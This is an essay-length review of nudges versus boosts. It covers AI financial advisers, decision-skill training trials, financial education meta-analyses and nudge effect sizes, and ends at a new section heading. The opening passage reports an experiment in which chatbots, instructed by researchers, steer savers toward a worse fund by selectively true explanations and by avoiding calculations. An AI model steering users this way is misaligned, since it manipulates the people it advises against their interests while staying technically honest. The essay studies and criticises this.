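The model gave bad advice because of the researchers' instructions. When they asked it neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. For the experiment, they told it that its main task was to help people understand the savings plan and the two funds. They also told it to steer people subtly towards the assigned fund if they seemed undecided or asked for a recommendation. They told it to avoid calculations unless someone asked for a simple one, so most savers were unlikely to hear about the rule that would have shown the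 advice was bad.

About 91% of the chatbot conversations mentioned the funds' fees. Each fund has one fee that is lower than the other's, so a chatbot can recommend either without saying anything false. Its explanation can leave the saver worse off even if it is accurate, relevant and easy to follow.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. Most of the chats also contained a clear recommendation, and in the researchers' analysis, advisers who gave one succeeded about 35 percentage points more often. An explanation that names no fund might have steered people much less, but no group received one, so the size of the difference is unknown.

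Among the savers who should have chosen fund B, about 88% did so without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted fund A. Greubel and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that financial literacy is enough protection. But many of these savers may have picked fund B just because its management fee was lower, which happened to be right for them, so the experiment doesn't show how someone who knew the full rule would have coped. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, each extra correct answer on a four-question financial quiz went with about a 5-point higher chance of choosing well, which suggests that financial literacy gives some protection, but not a lot.

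Disclosing the bank's interest didn't help, but savers learned only that another participant, representing the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice, not which fund would trigger it. A more specific disclosure might have worked better, though Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which even explicit labels on sponsored products made no significant difference. Customer satisfaction is also a weak sign of bad advice. On a five-point scale, savers rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

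### Questions instead of answers

Koralus proposes that AI should avoid this kind of steering by working like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students consider the important questions and lets them reach their own conclusions. The aim is a judgment that would stay the same whichever relevant question came up next, which Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek word for asking). People need only respond to relevant questions as they arise, because looking for every possible question would paralyse them.

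His example is a hungry person in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. The delivery app displays a banner about today's most popular dish, and the person orders that instead for fear of missing out. On reflection, they wouldn't consider popularity a good reason. The banner led them away from a choice they would have stood by, although they could still have ordered the fish.

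Koralus admits that asking questions doesn't guarantee respect, since people can phrase manipulation as a question. An adviser promoting fund B could ask, "Have you thought about what a 9% fee would do to your savings?" This sounds like an invitation to think, but it encourages someone paying in 45 units to choose the wrong fund.

Koralus therefore requires the AI to aim at the truth and to help the user do the same. The AI then needs a view of its own, and he accepts that a tutor's view guides which questions the student explores. This guidance seems harmless in a tutorial, where the student can read other philosophers and the tutor has no financial stake in the conclusion, but with a commercial adviser it brings back the problem of selective teaching.

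Koralus's safeguards are mostly about ownership. Users would control their own systems, draw their questions from communities they choose to join, and pick among competing AI agents. This would make it harder for one company or government to steer everyone. But a saver who can't compare two funds may not be able to compare two sets of questions about funds, and Koralus doesn't explain how beginners would choose well. He also concedes that nobody can fully settle which questions are appropriate, because doing so would require another inquiry, which would raise the same problem.

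He also doesn't show that users would become better at asking the questions themselves. If they didn't, his adviser would be only a short-term boost, even if it sounded Socratic.

### Who gets the blame

Hertwig and colleagues criticise nudging for helping governments treat obesity and poverty as failures of individual decision-making. Bovens makes the same criticism of boosts, since longer family meals do little about neighbourhoods without healthy food shops, and an app that makes maths fun at bedtime doesn't fix unequal school funding. He cites Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who argue that measures aimed at individuals displace changes to the system because politicians and business leaders like to hand responsibility back to individuals.

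Boosts may be more vulnerable to this objection than nudges. An employee who ends up with a bad default can blame whoever set it, but a saver who took the bank's lesson on fees and still chose badly seems to have no excuse. The bank also has a record that they completed it.

Supporters of boosts don't claim that skills are enough. Hertwig and colleagues point out that knowing the value of fresh air is useless in a building whose windows don't open. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills*, a summary of Herzog and Hertwig's 2025 review, calls for incentives and regulation alongside boosts. *A reply to Luc Bovens* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) adds that people have to fight for laws restricting corporations. More capable citizens might well be better at that. But this is the policy mix supporters would like, and Chater and Loewenstein worry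 that politicians will adopt only the cheap part of it.

In the lecture slides *Boosting good decisions*, Hertwig calls competences a counterweight to commercial nudging. They can be, but a saver shouldn't have to win an argument with a bank's chatbot to get a decent fund. Greubel and colleagues instead suggest a rule for the firm. If one product has the same benefits as another but sometimes pays less and never pays more, the firm shouldn't recommend it without documenting a reason specific to that client. This would protect savers whether they learn the rule for comparing fees, forget it or never wanted to learn it.

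### What the label can settle

Bovens says that people invented labels such as "nudge" and "boost" for academic marketing, and that these labels help little with moral analysis. Hertwig and colleagues reply that the labels show the assumptions about people and the values behind a policy, and that policymakers use them when choosing what to do. Both points can be true, because a label that works well for planning a programme can still be a poor way to judge one conversation.

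If an adviser really offers a long-term boost, the user knows that they are being taught, can refuse, and should end up able to do something new. That makes teaching a good starting point for an adviser whose users have different goals and enough time to learn. But advice can qualify as a long-term boost regardless of who picked the lesson, what the adviser left out, or who is harmed if the user gets it wrong.

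It also doesn't make steering disrespectful. A user may just want an answer, and insisting on a lesson can be as paternalistic as setting a default. A respectful adviser could give the saver with two funds both an answer and a lesson: "Fund B is better for you, and here is how to check." The saver can then take the answer, learn the rule, or use the rule to check whether the answer was honest.

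## What training in decision skills has achieved

Giving the saver a lesson along with the answer is worthwhile only if the saver remembers some of the lesson. Long before chatbots existed, researchers tried to teach people to make better decisions through classes, computer tutorials, games and phone messages. In some trials, people still used what they had learned a year later, while other courses had little effect. The trials also differ in whether they measured retention, which is how much of a skill remains after a delay, and transfer, which is applying a skill to problems unlike those practised.

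### Statistical reasoning

Many people get problems like the sepsis one wrong even when the numbers are given as counts (natural frequencies) instead of percentages. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed that natural frequencies help on average. In the full article, published in 2017, 24% of answers were correct with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with percentages.

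The advantage of natural frequencies shrank when both versions of a problem came with a picture or used a shortened form. In the sepsis case, the shortened form would give people the 8 and the 17 directly. These results suggest that natural frequencies help partly by saving people steps, which a good diagram can also do.

Natural frequencies also seem to help mainly people who are already good with numbers. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) reports this pattern in questionnaires given to 342 college students. If the same is true of patients, those who struggle with numbers will benefit least when a hospital rewrites its leaflets in natural frequencies.

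These comparisons concern how a problem is displayed, so they test a short-term boost. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's tutorial, which took less than two hours, taught people to convert percentages into counts themselves. They compared it with a tutorial that taught people to put the percentages into Bayes' theorem. The two groups did about equally well on new kinds of problem, but the group that learned to use counts did better straight after training and kept more of the skill over the following weeks.

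Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, tested more methods in a classroom. He taught 113 students to solve a problem about mammograms with Bayes's theorem, a two-by-two table, a grid of cases or a frequency tree. Each group got written instructions, a demonstration and time for questions. All four groups did equally well on new problems immediately afterwards, but four weeks later the students who had learned the theorem solved fewer problems than the others.

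The likely reason is that people can rebuild a tree after they have forgotten the details. A clinician who can't use Bayes' theorem because they have forgotten whether the 80% goes above or below the line can still solve the problem if they remember to start with 100 patients. They can split the patients into those with and without sepsis and work out the rest.

Training on simple problems can also help with harder ones. In one experiment, medical students learned to use natural frequencies on problems with two possible diagnoses and one clue, a symptom that was either present or absent. They then solved 40% of problems in which the clue could take three values, and 81% of problems with two clues. The skill transferred, but only from one textbook exercise to another. On a ward, nobody gives the doctor the three percentages or points out that there is a calculation to do.

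### Rules of thumb for small businesses

The training programme in the Dominican Republic, which taught owners to keep business and household money in separate drawers, is a tougher test because the owners had real businesses to run. In *Keeping It Simple*, Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014) ran it with a bank that lends to people on low incomes, randomly assigning 1,193 of its clients to a standard accounting course, a course on rules of thumb, or no training. About 90% of the clients were women, and a typical business had sales of about $85 a week.

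Both courses met once a week for three hours, the accounting course for six weeks and the other for five. The first three classes of both covered spending, saving and debt. After that, the accounting group learned cash accounting and how to manage working capital, while the other group learned to use the drawer rule, estimate profit from changes in cash, and pay themselves a fixed salary.

The researchers surveyed the owners at least 12 months after the training ended. The table compares these owners with owners who got no training.

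| Outcome | No training | Standard accounting | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep business and personal cash separate | 71% | no change | +8 points |
| Keep accounting records | 58% | +4 points | +11 points |
| Keep separate business and personal accounts | 50% | +3 points | +12 points |
| Set aside cash for business expenses | 48% | +7 points | +12 points |
| Contradict themselves when reporting sales or profits | 50% | −4 points | −9 points |

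All the changes in the right-hand column are statistically significant. In the accounting column, only the 7-point rise in setting cash aside is.

The last row is the most convincing, because after five weeks of being told to keep records, owners might falsely claim that they do, but consistent answers are harder to fake. The researchers counted an error when, for example, an owner reported selling more in a bad week than in a good one.

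Across the whole sample, the difference between the rule-of-thumb course and the accounting course was mostly too small to be reliable. It was clearest among the quarter of owners who had managed their finances worst at the start. For them, the rules of thumb improved an index of business practices by 0.28, compared with 0.07 for accounting. The accounting course may even have hurt this group, whose members contradicted themselves more often afterwards and reported much lower sales in bad weeks. Drexler and colleagues suggest that these owners may have wasted time on methods they couldn't get to work, or become more realistic about what they sold. The second explanation doesn't fit well with the increase in contradictions.

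Better-educated owners did not have this trouble with accounting. Their errors fell by 12 points after the standard course and by 6 after the rules-of-thumb course, though neither the 6-point drop nor the difference between the courses was reliable. So giving everyone the simplest lesson would be a mistake.

The evidence on sales is much weaker. The rules of thumb raised an index of sales by about 0.11 standard deviations, with the clearest gain in bad weeks. But the bad-week effect is significant only with an adjustment for the owners' sales before the training, and the owners themselves decided which weeks counted as bad. Sales also fell slightly at firms that had more trained competitors nearby, so some of the gain may have come from customers switching shops.

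### Testing the rules again

In *Less is More*, Arráiz, Bhanot and Calero (2019) independently tested the idea with 2,408 small business owners in Ecuador. One group took a much shorter course on rules of thumb, a single four-hour class. These owners learned, for instance, to start each day with the same amount in the cash box and to replace only the stock they had sold. A second group got traditional accounting training, and a third got none.

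About a year later, owners invited to the short class had 7.3% higher sales and 8.2% higher profits than those with no training. The traditional training had no detectable effect. Only 54% of the invited owners attended the short class, so if the invitation had no effect on those who stayed away, sales rose by about 14% among those who came (7.3 / 0.54).

However, the two kinds of training differed in more than content. In the traditional lessons, a bank officer visited the owner's shop for 15 to 30 minutes at a time and went through a flip chart. The short class had group exercises, and owners went home with cash boxes and a financial journal. It also came with a voluntary 30-day challenge, in which bank officers checked whether owners were following the rules and rewarded them with stickers and a chance to win a cash register. About nine in ten attendees took part in the challenge. The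 rules might have had much less effect without the cash boxes, the checks or the rewards.

There are other reasons to be careful with the 7.3%. The researchers assigned bank officers to the three groups, and each officer's clients joined the same group. With only 35 officers, a few unusually good ones could make a difference. The owners in the short-class group also had higher sales and profits to begin with, although the analysis adjusts for this. The Ecuadorian gains came on regular and good days, whereas the Dominican gains came mainly in bad weeks, so if both results are right, the rules are helping in different ways.

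The benefits were larger for women and for people who did poorly on a test of recalling strings of digits. Arráiz and colleagues suspect that simple rules help most when people have little attention to spare. This fits the Dominican finding that simplicity mattered most for the owners who were struggling, although having a lot to think about is a different problem from having little schooling.

Even a four-hour class is hard to offer to millions of people, so Cole, Joshi and Schoar (2024), in *Heuristics on Call*, sent business owners in India and the Philippines a recorded phone message once a week for 20 to 22 weeks. The messages improved business practices by 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations, roughly a quarter to a half of the improvement of about 0.25 that the Dominican classes achieved on a similar index. Cole and colleagues found no evidence of higher sales or profits, but their estimates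 were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful gain or loss.

These trials had better results than most. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, recent trials and meta-analyses have found that financial training has a limited effect on what small business owners do and earn. Drexler and colleagues describe a course in Peru that greatly improved owners' knowledge of financial terms and their self-reported practices, but had mixed results for sales.

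### Why two reviews of financial education disagree

Research on financial education for the general public looks contradictory at first. In *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (2014), Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer reviewed 201 studies and found that education explained only 0.1% of the variation in financial behaviour. In *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors* (2022), Tim Kaiser, Annamaria Lusardi and colleagues combined the results of 76 randomised experiments involving more than 160,000 people and concluded that education works, with effects large enough to matter.

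Much of the disagreement disappears when both results are in the same units. Explaining 0.1% of the variation means a correlation of about 0.03 (the square root of 0.001). With two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations between people with and without the training. Kaiser and colleagues estimate the effect on behaviour at about 0.1 standard deviations. The earlier review's estimate implies that training moves an average person from the 50th percentile to between the 52nd and 53rd, and the later review's implies a move to the 54th. The effect is larger than "only 0.1%" suggests and smaller than "economically meaningful" suggests.

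The two teams also used different evidence. Kaiser and colleagues included only randomised experiments, many of which didn't exist in 2014. Fernandes and colleagues also included studies without random assignment, whose results can easily mislead. In the Dominican trial, for example, the owners who came to class had more schooling than those who stayed away, so comparing the two groups would have made the course look better than it was. Fernandes and colleagues found that the link between financial knowledge and good behaviour was much weaker when they accounted for people's psychological traits.

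Drexler and colleagues mention a 2001 analysis which found that people accumulated more assets if their state had required financial education in high school. A later analysis of the same policy, with a larger sample, found little effect.

There is good evidence that financial education has some effect, but much less evidence that the effect lasts two years. Fernandes and colleagues found that even courses with many hours of teaching had almost no effect on behaviour after 20 months. Kaiser and colleagues saw no clear sign that the effects fade quickly, but few of their experiments followed people for that long.

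Both averages also combine very different courses. As Drexler and colleagues point out, a disappointing result could mean that the skill is useless or that the course taught it badly. Their own two courses taught similar material, but their results differed considerably among the weakest owners. A lesson designer can learn more from such a comparison than from an average over dozens of unrelated programmes.

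Fernandes and colleagues suggest teaching people just before they need to decide. People who learn about mortgages while house-hunting need to remember the lesson for only a few days, compared with ten years if they learn it at school. An AI adviser is well placed to teach them at that point, because users tend to ask about mortgages when they want one.

### Training against biases

*Debiasing Decisions*, by Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015), challenged psychologists' earlier view that training could do little about biases such as anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first number one sees. It reported two experiments that together covered six biases. Participants either watched an instructional video or played a computer game. The game let them make biased decisions, showed them their biases and gave them practice in avoiding them.

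Scores on tests of bias fell by at least 32% immediately after the game and at least 19% after the video. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24% and 19%. These results are impressive for a single session, but the tests measured the same biases that the training had explained, and people taking such a test have good reason to suspect trick questions.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a training session against confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without being told that it was connected to the training. Because of the timetable, some did the case before the training and some after it.

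Students who had already had the training were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, which confirmed their initial belief. This is some of the best evidence that people can use a decision skill when nobody reminds them to. However, it comes from one decision in a single case where the right answer was to hold back, so a course that only made students more cautious would also have helped. The trained students' written explanations suggest that they had searched for evidence in a less one-sided way, but a second case in which boldness was the right choice would have been more convincing.

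### Checking sources online

Lateral reading means looking up what others say about a website before believing it, whereas vertical reading means staying on the page and thinking hard about what it says. Herzog and Hertwig recommend teaching lateral reading because professional fact-checkers work this way. It also requires less expertise. Most people can't judge a claim about vaccine chemistry, but they can find out in a minute that the site belongs to a company selling an alternative to vaccines.

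Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested the teaching of lateral reading in high schools across an American city. Teachers gave 271 students six 50-minute lessons as part of their government course. These students became significantly better at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning them at random, so the classes may have differed in other ways, such as how keen their teachers were.

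The trial compared students before and after the lessons, so it shows that they learned the method but not whether they retained it or how often they used it at home. The hardest part is thinking to ask whether a website is trustworthy, which students must do on their own when browsing but not when a test question prompts them.

### Why some skills last

The trials differ a lot in what they can show about retention and transfer.

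| Training | Teaching time | Longest follow-up | Test of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-frequency tutorial | Under 2 hours | 15 weeks | New written problems |
| Rules of thumb, Dominican Republic | 15 hours | At least 12 months | None beyond the owner's own business |
| Rules of thumb, Ecuador | 4 hours and a 30-day challenge | About a year | None beyond the owner's own business |
| Game or video against biases | One session | At least 2 months | An unannounced business case, in the 2019 trial |
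| Lateral reading lessons | 5 hours | None | Judging online sources |

The more successful methods require people to remember very little. An owner can look in a drawer and see why the money in it is the profit. With a formula or a ledger, missing one step can ruin the result, and the person may not notice. The common explanation that procedures last while facts fade is too simple, because Bayes' theorem and standard accounting are also procedures. It is plausible that facts fade, but none of these trials directly compares a fact with a procedure.

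Practice might also matter, but the evidence is mixed. The game against biases, which included practice and feedback, reduced bias by about 13 points more than the video did immediately afterwards, but only about 4 points more two months later. (Both figures are rough, because they compare the smallest reductions found for each method.) In the Dominican Republic, half of the owners in each course also got visits from a trainer, who went over the material and checked their books. These visits made no significant difference. Extra practice may do little for people who have already grasped a simple rule, and it can't make a method work for people who find it too complicated.

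What people do after the training probably matters more. A shop owner handles cash every day and so uses the drawer rule constantly. The two drawers are also a permanent reminder, much like chocolate that someone has hidden from themselves. An owner who still follows the rule a year later could be doing so because of memory, habit or the drawers themselves. The students who learned natural frequencies had no such help, so their results after 15 weeks are better evidence of retention in the strict sense, even though the period is shorter.

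This matters for decisions that people face rarely. Someone who chooses a pension fund once every ten years gets no practice in between and has no drawer to look at. None of the trials in the table tested a skill that had gone unused for anywhere near that long.

The evidence on transfer is even thinner. Nobody checked whether owners who had learned to separate their cash also got better at judging a loan, or whether students who could solve the mammogram problem were harder to fool with a misleading graph. Herzog and Hertwig list one kind of training with effects far beyond the original exercise. Schoolchildren learn to picture a goal and the obstacle in its way, then plan how they will respond to the obstacle. This can improve their reading and reduce the gap between richer and poorer children in enrolment in higher education. But controlling one's own attention helps in almost any lesson,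 so it is more widely useful than a rule that applies only to comparing fund fees.

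## Nudges and boosts tested on the same problem

Most of the training trials compared a course with another course or with no course. They show that people can learn to decide better, but not whether a nudge would have improved the same decisions with less effort. A few experiments have tested a nudge and a boost on the same task. Their results are hard to interpret because much of what the researchers called a boost taught no skill, and almost none of the experiments checked what people did afterwards.

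### Posters about clean hands

*Improving hand hygiene in hospitals* (Van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2021) tested a nudge and a boost on nurses in a Dutch hospital. The nudge, used in one ward, was a set of posters with the slogan "in good hands", which presented hand-cleaning as a way of caring for patients instead of a chore. The boost, used in a second ward, was a set of posters with the statistic that one in twenty patients catches an infection in hospital. A third ward got no posters. An observer recorded whether nurses cleaned their hands at 348 moments when they should have.

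| Ward | Two checks before | With posters up | A week later, posters gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 52%, 53% | 89% | 75% |
| Boost | 48%, 56% | 77% | 80% |
| No posters | 57%, 44% | 55% | 61% |

(The percentages follow from the coefficients that the researchers report for each ward.)

The nudge did better at first, and the boost seemed to last longer. Van Roekel and colleagues rightly call the second finding tentative. The last column rests on 67 observations across three wards, so the gap between 75% and 80% is a difference of one or two observations. Compliance in the ward without posters fell by 13 points between the first two checks, although nothing had changed. In the analysis that compares all three wards, neither poster had a statistically significant effect a week after it came down.

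The boost poster also probably doesn't qualify as a boost. Nurses already know how to clean their hands and that dirty hands spread infection. The poster told them how common infections are, which makes it closer to an educative nudge, although Herzog and Hertwig include it in their table of boosts. It also included the fact that infections with a resistant bacterium fell by half in two American hospitals after staff improved their hand hygiene. This has the same flaw as telling people that a cancer test cuts their risk by a third, because readers can't tell how many infections were prevented. The nudge poster listed the five moments when nurses should clean their hands, so it arguably contained more of a procedure than the boost poster did.

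### Paying for flood insurance

Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, asked people recruited online to imagine owning a $300,000 house on the American coast. The house had a 1% chance each year of a flood causing $75,000 of damage. The average loss was therefore $750 a year, or $62.50 a month. The 320 people in the analysis stated the most they would pay for insurance, up to $125 a month.

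The boost was a short text on how to read a percentage as a count, followed by the risk written as "1% (or 1 in 100)". One nudge added that the chance of a flood over 30 years is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). A stronger nudge showed pictures of flooded towns and a reminder of a recent hurricane season, then gave the same figure.

Compared with people who saw only the 1% figure, those who got the stronger nudge would pay about $12.50 a month more. Those who got the boost would pay about $10.70 less, though this estimate is less certain. The 30-year figure without the pictures had no reliable effect. Bradt concludes that nudges work better here, because the aim was to get more people to buy insurance.

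That aim suits a nudge but not a boost, which can succeed even if people decide against insurance. It would be fairer to compare how accurately each group judged the risk, and on this the results are mixed. Among people interested in buying insurance, those who got the boost would pay $60.97 on average, very close to the expected loss of $62.50, while those who got the stronger nudge would pay $72.51. But about 19% of the boosted group wanted no insurance at all, and including them lowers the average to $49.63. The expected loss is also not the correct price for everyone, since a cautious homeowner can sensibly pay extra to avoid losing $75,000.

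Bradt attributes the drop to "1 in 100" sounding too rare to worry about. If so, the text changed how the risk felt without improving anyone's reasoning. The text did offer a usable rule, but the experiment gave people no practice with it, didn't test whether they understood it, and ended the same day.

### Doing the sum or teaching it

*Optimising nudges and boosts for financial decisions under uncertainty* (Franklin, Folke and Ruggeri, 2019) most closely matches an AI adviser's choice between answering and teaching. Participants chose between a sure amount and a gamble, such as $200 for certain or a 25% chance of $910. In this example, the gamble has the higher expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it (0.25 × $910 = $227.50).

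The researchers split 1,009 Americans into four groups. One got no help, and another saw the expected values already worked out, which the researchers called a disclosure nudge. A third learned which option was most popular. The fourth, the boost group, had a lesson on calculating expected values and had to work out three correctly before continuing. This group then made eight new choices without seeing the answers, and the boost trained a skill, at least for a few minutes.

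The lesson worked best for choices about winning money, and the displayed values worked best for choices about losing it. Both mainly helped people who had chosen badly beforehand. Compared with no help, the lesson slightly lowered scores among people who had already chosen well between possible gains. In a replication with 414 people in Serbia, the pattern was similar for gains, but there was no reliable effect for losses.

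All the gambles on gains in this experiment were worth taking, and all those on losses were worth refusing, so the lesson might just have made people bolder. In *Boosting promotes advantageous risk-taking*, Folke, Bertoldo and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by giving 389 Italians both good and bad gambles of each kind. The lesson encouraged people to take the good gambles. Displaying the values had a smaller effect, but it helped about equally with good and bad gambles.

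Calling this better decision-making is still problematic. The Serbian participants also made one choice between gains for real money, worth about two euros. Of those who had the lesson, 46% took the better gamble, compared with 28% of those who had no help and 24% of those who saw the expected values. The groups were small, so these figures are rough. Most people who saw the expected values took the sure thing, perhaps because they preferred certainty rather than because they misunderstood the sums.

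The lesson taught the calculation, but it also told people to choose the option with the highest expected value and explained why. This is good advice for someone who will face hundreds of small gambles, but it can be bad advice for a single large one, and Folke and colleagues acknowledge that a person can reasonably choose the option with the lower expected value. A boost is supposed to serve people's own goals, so a lesson that tells them what to maximise is partly steering them. A version that taught only the calculation would have shown how much of the effect came from the skill.

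### Half a year of saving electricity

The longest comparison ran for 29 weeks in student dormitories, from November 2021 to June 2022. Researchers randomly assigned students to three groups, all of which could see their energy use and find tips on saving. The nudge group also saw a graph comparing them with other participants, and could pledge to save 10%. The boost group had stickers on the cooker, fridge and bathroom door, with a code to scan for a new tip each week. The third group got a table of their consumption and a list of links.

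The boosted students used 6.3% less electricity than the group with the links, and the nudged students used 20.4% more. The boosted students therefore used about 22% less than the nudged ones (0.937 / 1.204 = 0.78). That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed reliably from the one with the links. Hot water use did not differ reliably between any of the groups.

There are several reasons to doubt that this result shows boosts work better than nudges. Only 65 students remained in the analysis, and the researchers had no record of how much electricity each had used before the trial. The boosted group already used significantly less than the nudged group in the first four weeks, when they had seen only a few tips. If the tips were building a skill, the gap should have started small. It seems more likely that some of the gap existed before the trial.

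The evidence that students learned anything is also weak. The boosted students opened more tips and became more confident about saving energy, but they scored no better than the others on an energy-saving quiz in the final survey. Only 31 students answered that survey, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The stickers also stayed on the fridge all year, so they could have worked as reminders even for students who never scanned them.

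The nudge may have been an unusually poor one. *Not Every Nudge Works*, a summary by the German economics institute ZEW of research on household energy use during the gas crisis, warns that comparing households with each other can backfire. The trial also stopped measuring when the tips ended after 29 weeks, so it is unknown whether the students kept saving electricity once the stickers came down.

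### Using both together

*Sustainable Dietary Choices Improved by Reflection Before a Nudge* (Sanchayan Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which people in Britain ordered imaginary meals from a menu. Their choices shifted most towards climate-friendly food when they first pledged to eat sustainably and then saw a menu that presented the greener dishes by default. This combination is a nudge plus, since the pledge makes people think before the default takes effect.

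The result is encouraging for designers who want to keep a default without hiding it. But nobody ate or paid for the food, and people often don't act on intentions like these. The pledge also didn't teach anyone which meals cause fewer emissions. It may have worked because people don't like to contradict a promise they just made, which would make it a second nudge. The dormitory researchers classified their pledge as a nudge too.

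A more recent field experiment by Igei, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), *Synergistic effects of nudges and boosts in environmental education*, used a board game to teach Japanese schoolchildren about the environment. The researchers randomly varied whether the lessons also included nudges, such as setting an energy-saving goal, or boosts, and measured both short-term and long-term effects. As the title suggests, they argue that the two approaches reinforce each other. This seems plausible, because a goal gives a child a reason to use what the lesson taught. But goal-setting requires a good deal of thought and cooperation, so this is another nudge that many people would call a boost.

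The four direct comparisons differ most on the two points that matter for building skill:

| Task | What the boost was | Did it train a skill? | Which did better? | Measured after the help ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning hands | Poster with infection facts | No | Nudge while posters were up | Yes, a week later |
| Flood insurance | Short text on reading percentages | Slightly, without practice | Nudge, if more demand is better | No |
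| Gambles | Lesson with three exercises | Yes | Boost for gains, nudge for losses | Only on new gambles minutes later |
| Electricity | Weekly tips | Unclear | Boost | No |

None of the experiments in the table taught people a real skill and compared it with a nudge months later. Such an experiment would also need to test the boost against a default, the nudge with the best record, because none of the four boosts was compared with one.

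### How large the effects of nudges are

Estimates of how well nudges work range from substantial to almost nothing. *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022), combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, by Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022), reanalysed the same data and estimated an effect of 0.04, with a credible interval from 0 to 0.14.

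Publication bias arises because journals prefer striking results and researchers often don't write up dull ones. It distorts small trials most. With 100 people in each group, a trial needs a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.04 and only the significant trials get published, every published estimate will be at least seven times the true effect. Maier and colleagues used statistical models to estimate what the missing results would have looked like. These models depend on assumptions about which results go missing, so their estimate of 0.04 isn't exact.

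Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of this guesswork in *RCTs to Scale* (2022). They obtained the records of 126 trials, published or not, by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

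The nudge units' result is close to Maier's. The increase of 1.4 percentage points was about 8% of the starting level, so the starting level was around 17%. A rise from 17% to a little under 19% is roughly 0.05 standard deviations. Two different methods therefore suggest that a typical nudge does very little. But a typical nudge at these agencies was a reworded letter or a reminder email, and an average near zero can still include some nudges that work well. Maier and colleagues also found large differences between nudges, and they considered the evidence inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

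Defaults have a much stronger record than reminders. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Most of these studies were published, so the true figure is probably lower. Defaults plausibly work better than reminders because they take effect when people do nothing, whereas people have to open, read and act on a reminder letter.

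Even defaults don't work everywhere. *Default options and insurance demand* reports that making flood insurance the default raised the chance of insuring by 17 to 18 percentage points among Dutch homeowners with little or no experience of floods. In the UK it had no overall effect. The effect of a default can also shrink over time. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, James Choi and colleagues (2024) tracked American pension savings after automatic enrolment. Many employees changed jobs and withdrew the money, and the lasting increase in saving was only about 0.6% of income.

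The low averages for nudges give little support to boosts. Nobody has collected every boost trial, published and unpublished, as DellaVigna and Linos did for nudges. The head-to-head experiments include one with three wards and one with 65 students, and results from studies this small tend to shrink. It would be unfair to compare a corrected average for nudges with an uncorrected result for a boost.

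### Whether nudges make people worse at deciding

An adviser that steers people might weaken their skills. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot* warns that employees steered by digital nudges may gradually become less able and less willing to think about the ethics of what they do. It also warns that AI assistants will make such steering much more common, because companies can customise them to direct their staff.

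This is a reasonable worry, but the article presents it only as something that "may" happen. Its main example is software that offers staff bonus points or money for keeping their five-star customer ratings, which isn't a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. People who are paid for ratings may well start caring about the rating instead of the customer. If so, the payment is the cause, and a default with no money attached could be harmless in this respect.

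*Libertarian Paternalism, Information Production, and Financial Decision Making* (Bruce Carlin, Simon Gervais and Gustavo Manso, 2013) gives a better reason to think that defaults could do damage. In its economic model, people treat a default as a hint about what is good for them, so they gather less information of their own and have less to pass on to others. The default is worth having if its benefits outweigh the loss from the learning it discourages. But the model doesn't show how large that loss is among real savers.

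The most direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment, *'Good Nudge Lullaby'* (de Haan and Linde, 2018). Some participants first made a series of decisions with good defaults, and others with random ones. Those who had started with good defaults were later more likely to accept whatever default they were given, and so made worse decisions.

This doesn't prove that they had lost a skill, because they may have been as able to work out the answer as before but stopped trying, which is sensible when the default has usually been right. A warning that the defaults had changed might have been enough to make them check again, whereas someone who had forgotten how to do the calculation, or never learned it, would need more than that.

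The field experiments show no sign of erosion, but they were poorly suited to detecting it. Nurses in the nudged ward cleaned their hands more often a week after the posters came down than before the posters went up, but they had been nudged for only a few weeks, on a task they had done for years. In the dormitories, the nudged students did no worse than the others on the energy quiz, but so few people took it that a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

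Many defaults also apply to decisions that people have never practised. An employee who has always accepted the company's pension rate hasn't lost the ability to choose one, though they may have missed the chance to learn. The risk of losing a skill is greater in work such as medical diagnosis, where doctors already have the skill and maintain it by using it. De Haan and Linde's result suggests that a reliable adviser could be a particular problem there, because doctors have less reason to check its advice the more often it is right.

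## How an AI tutor taught people to plan

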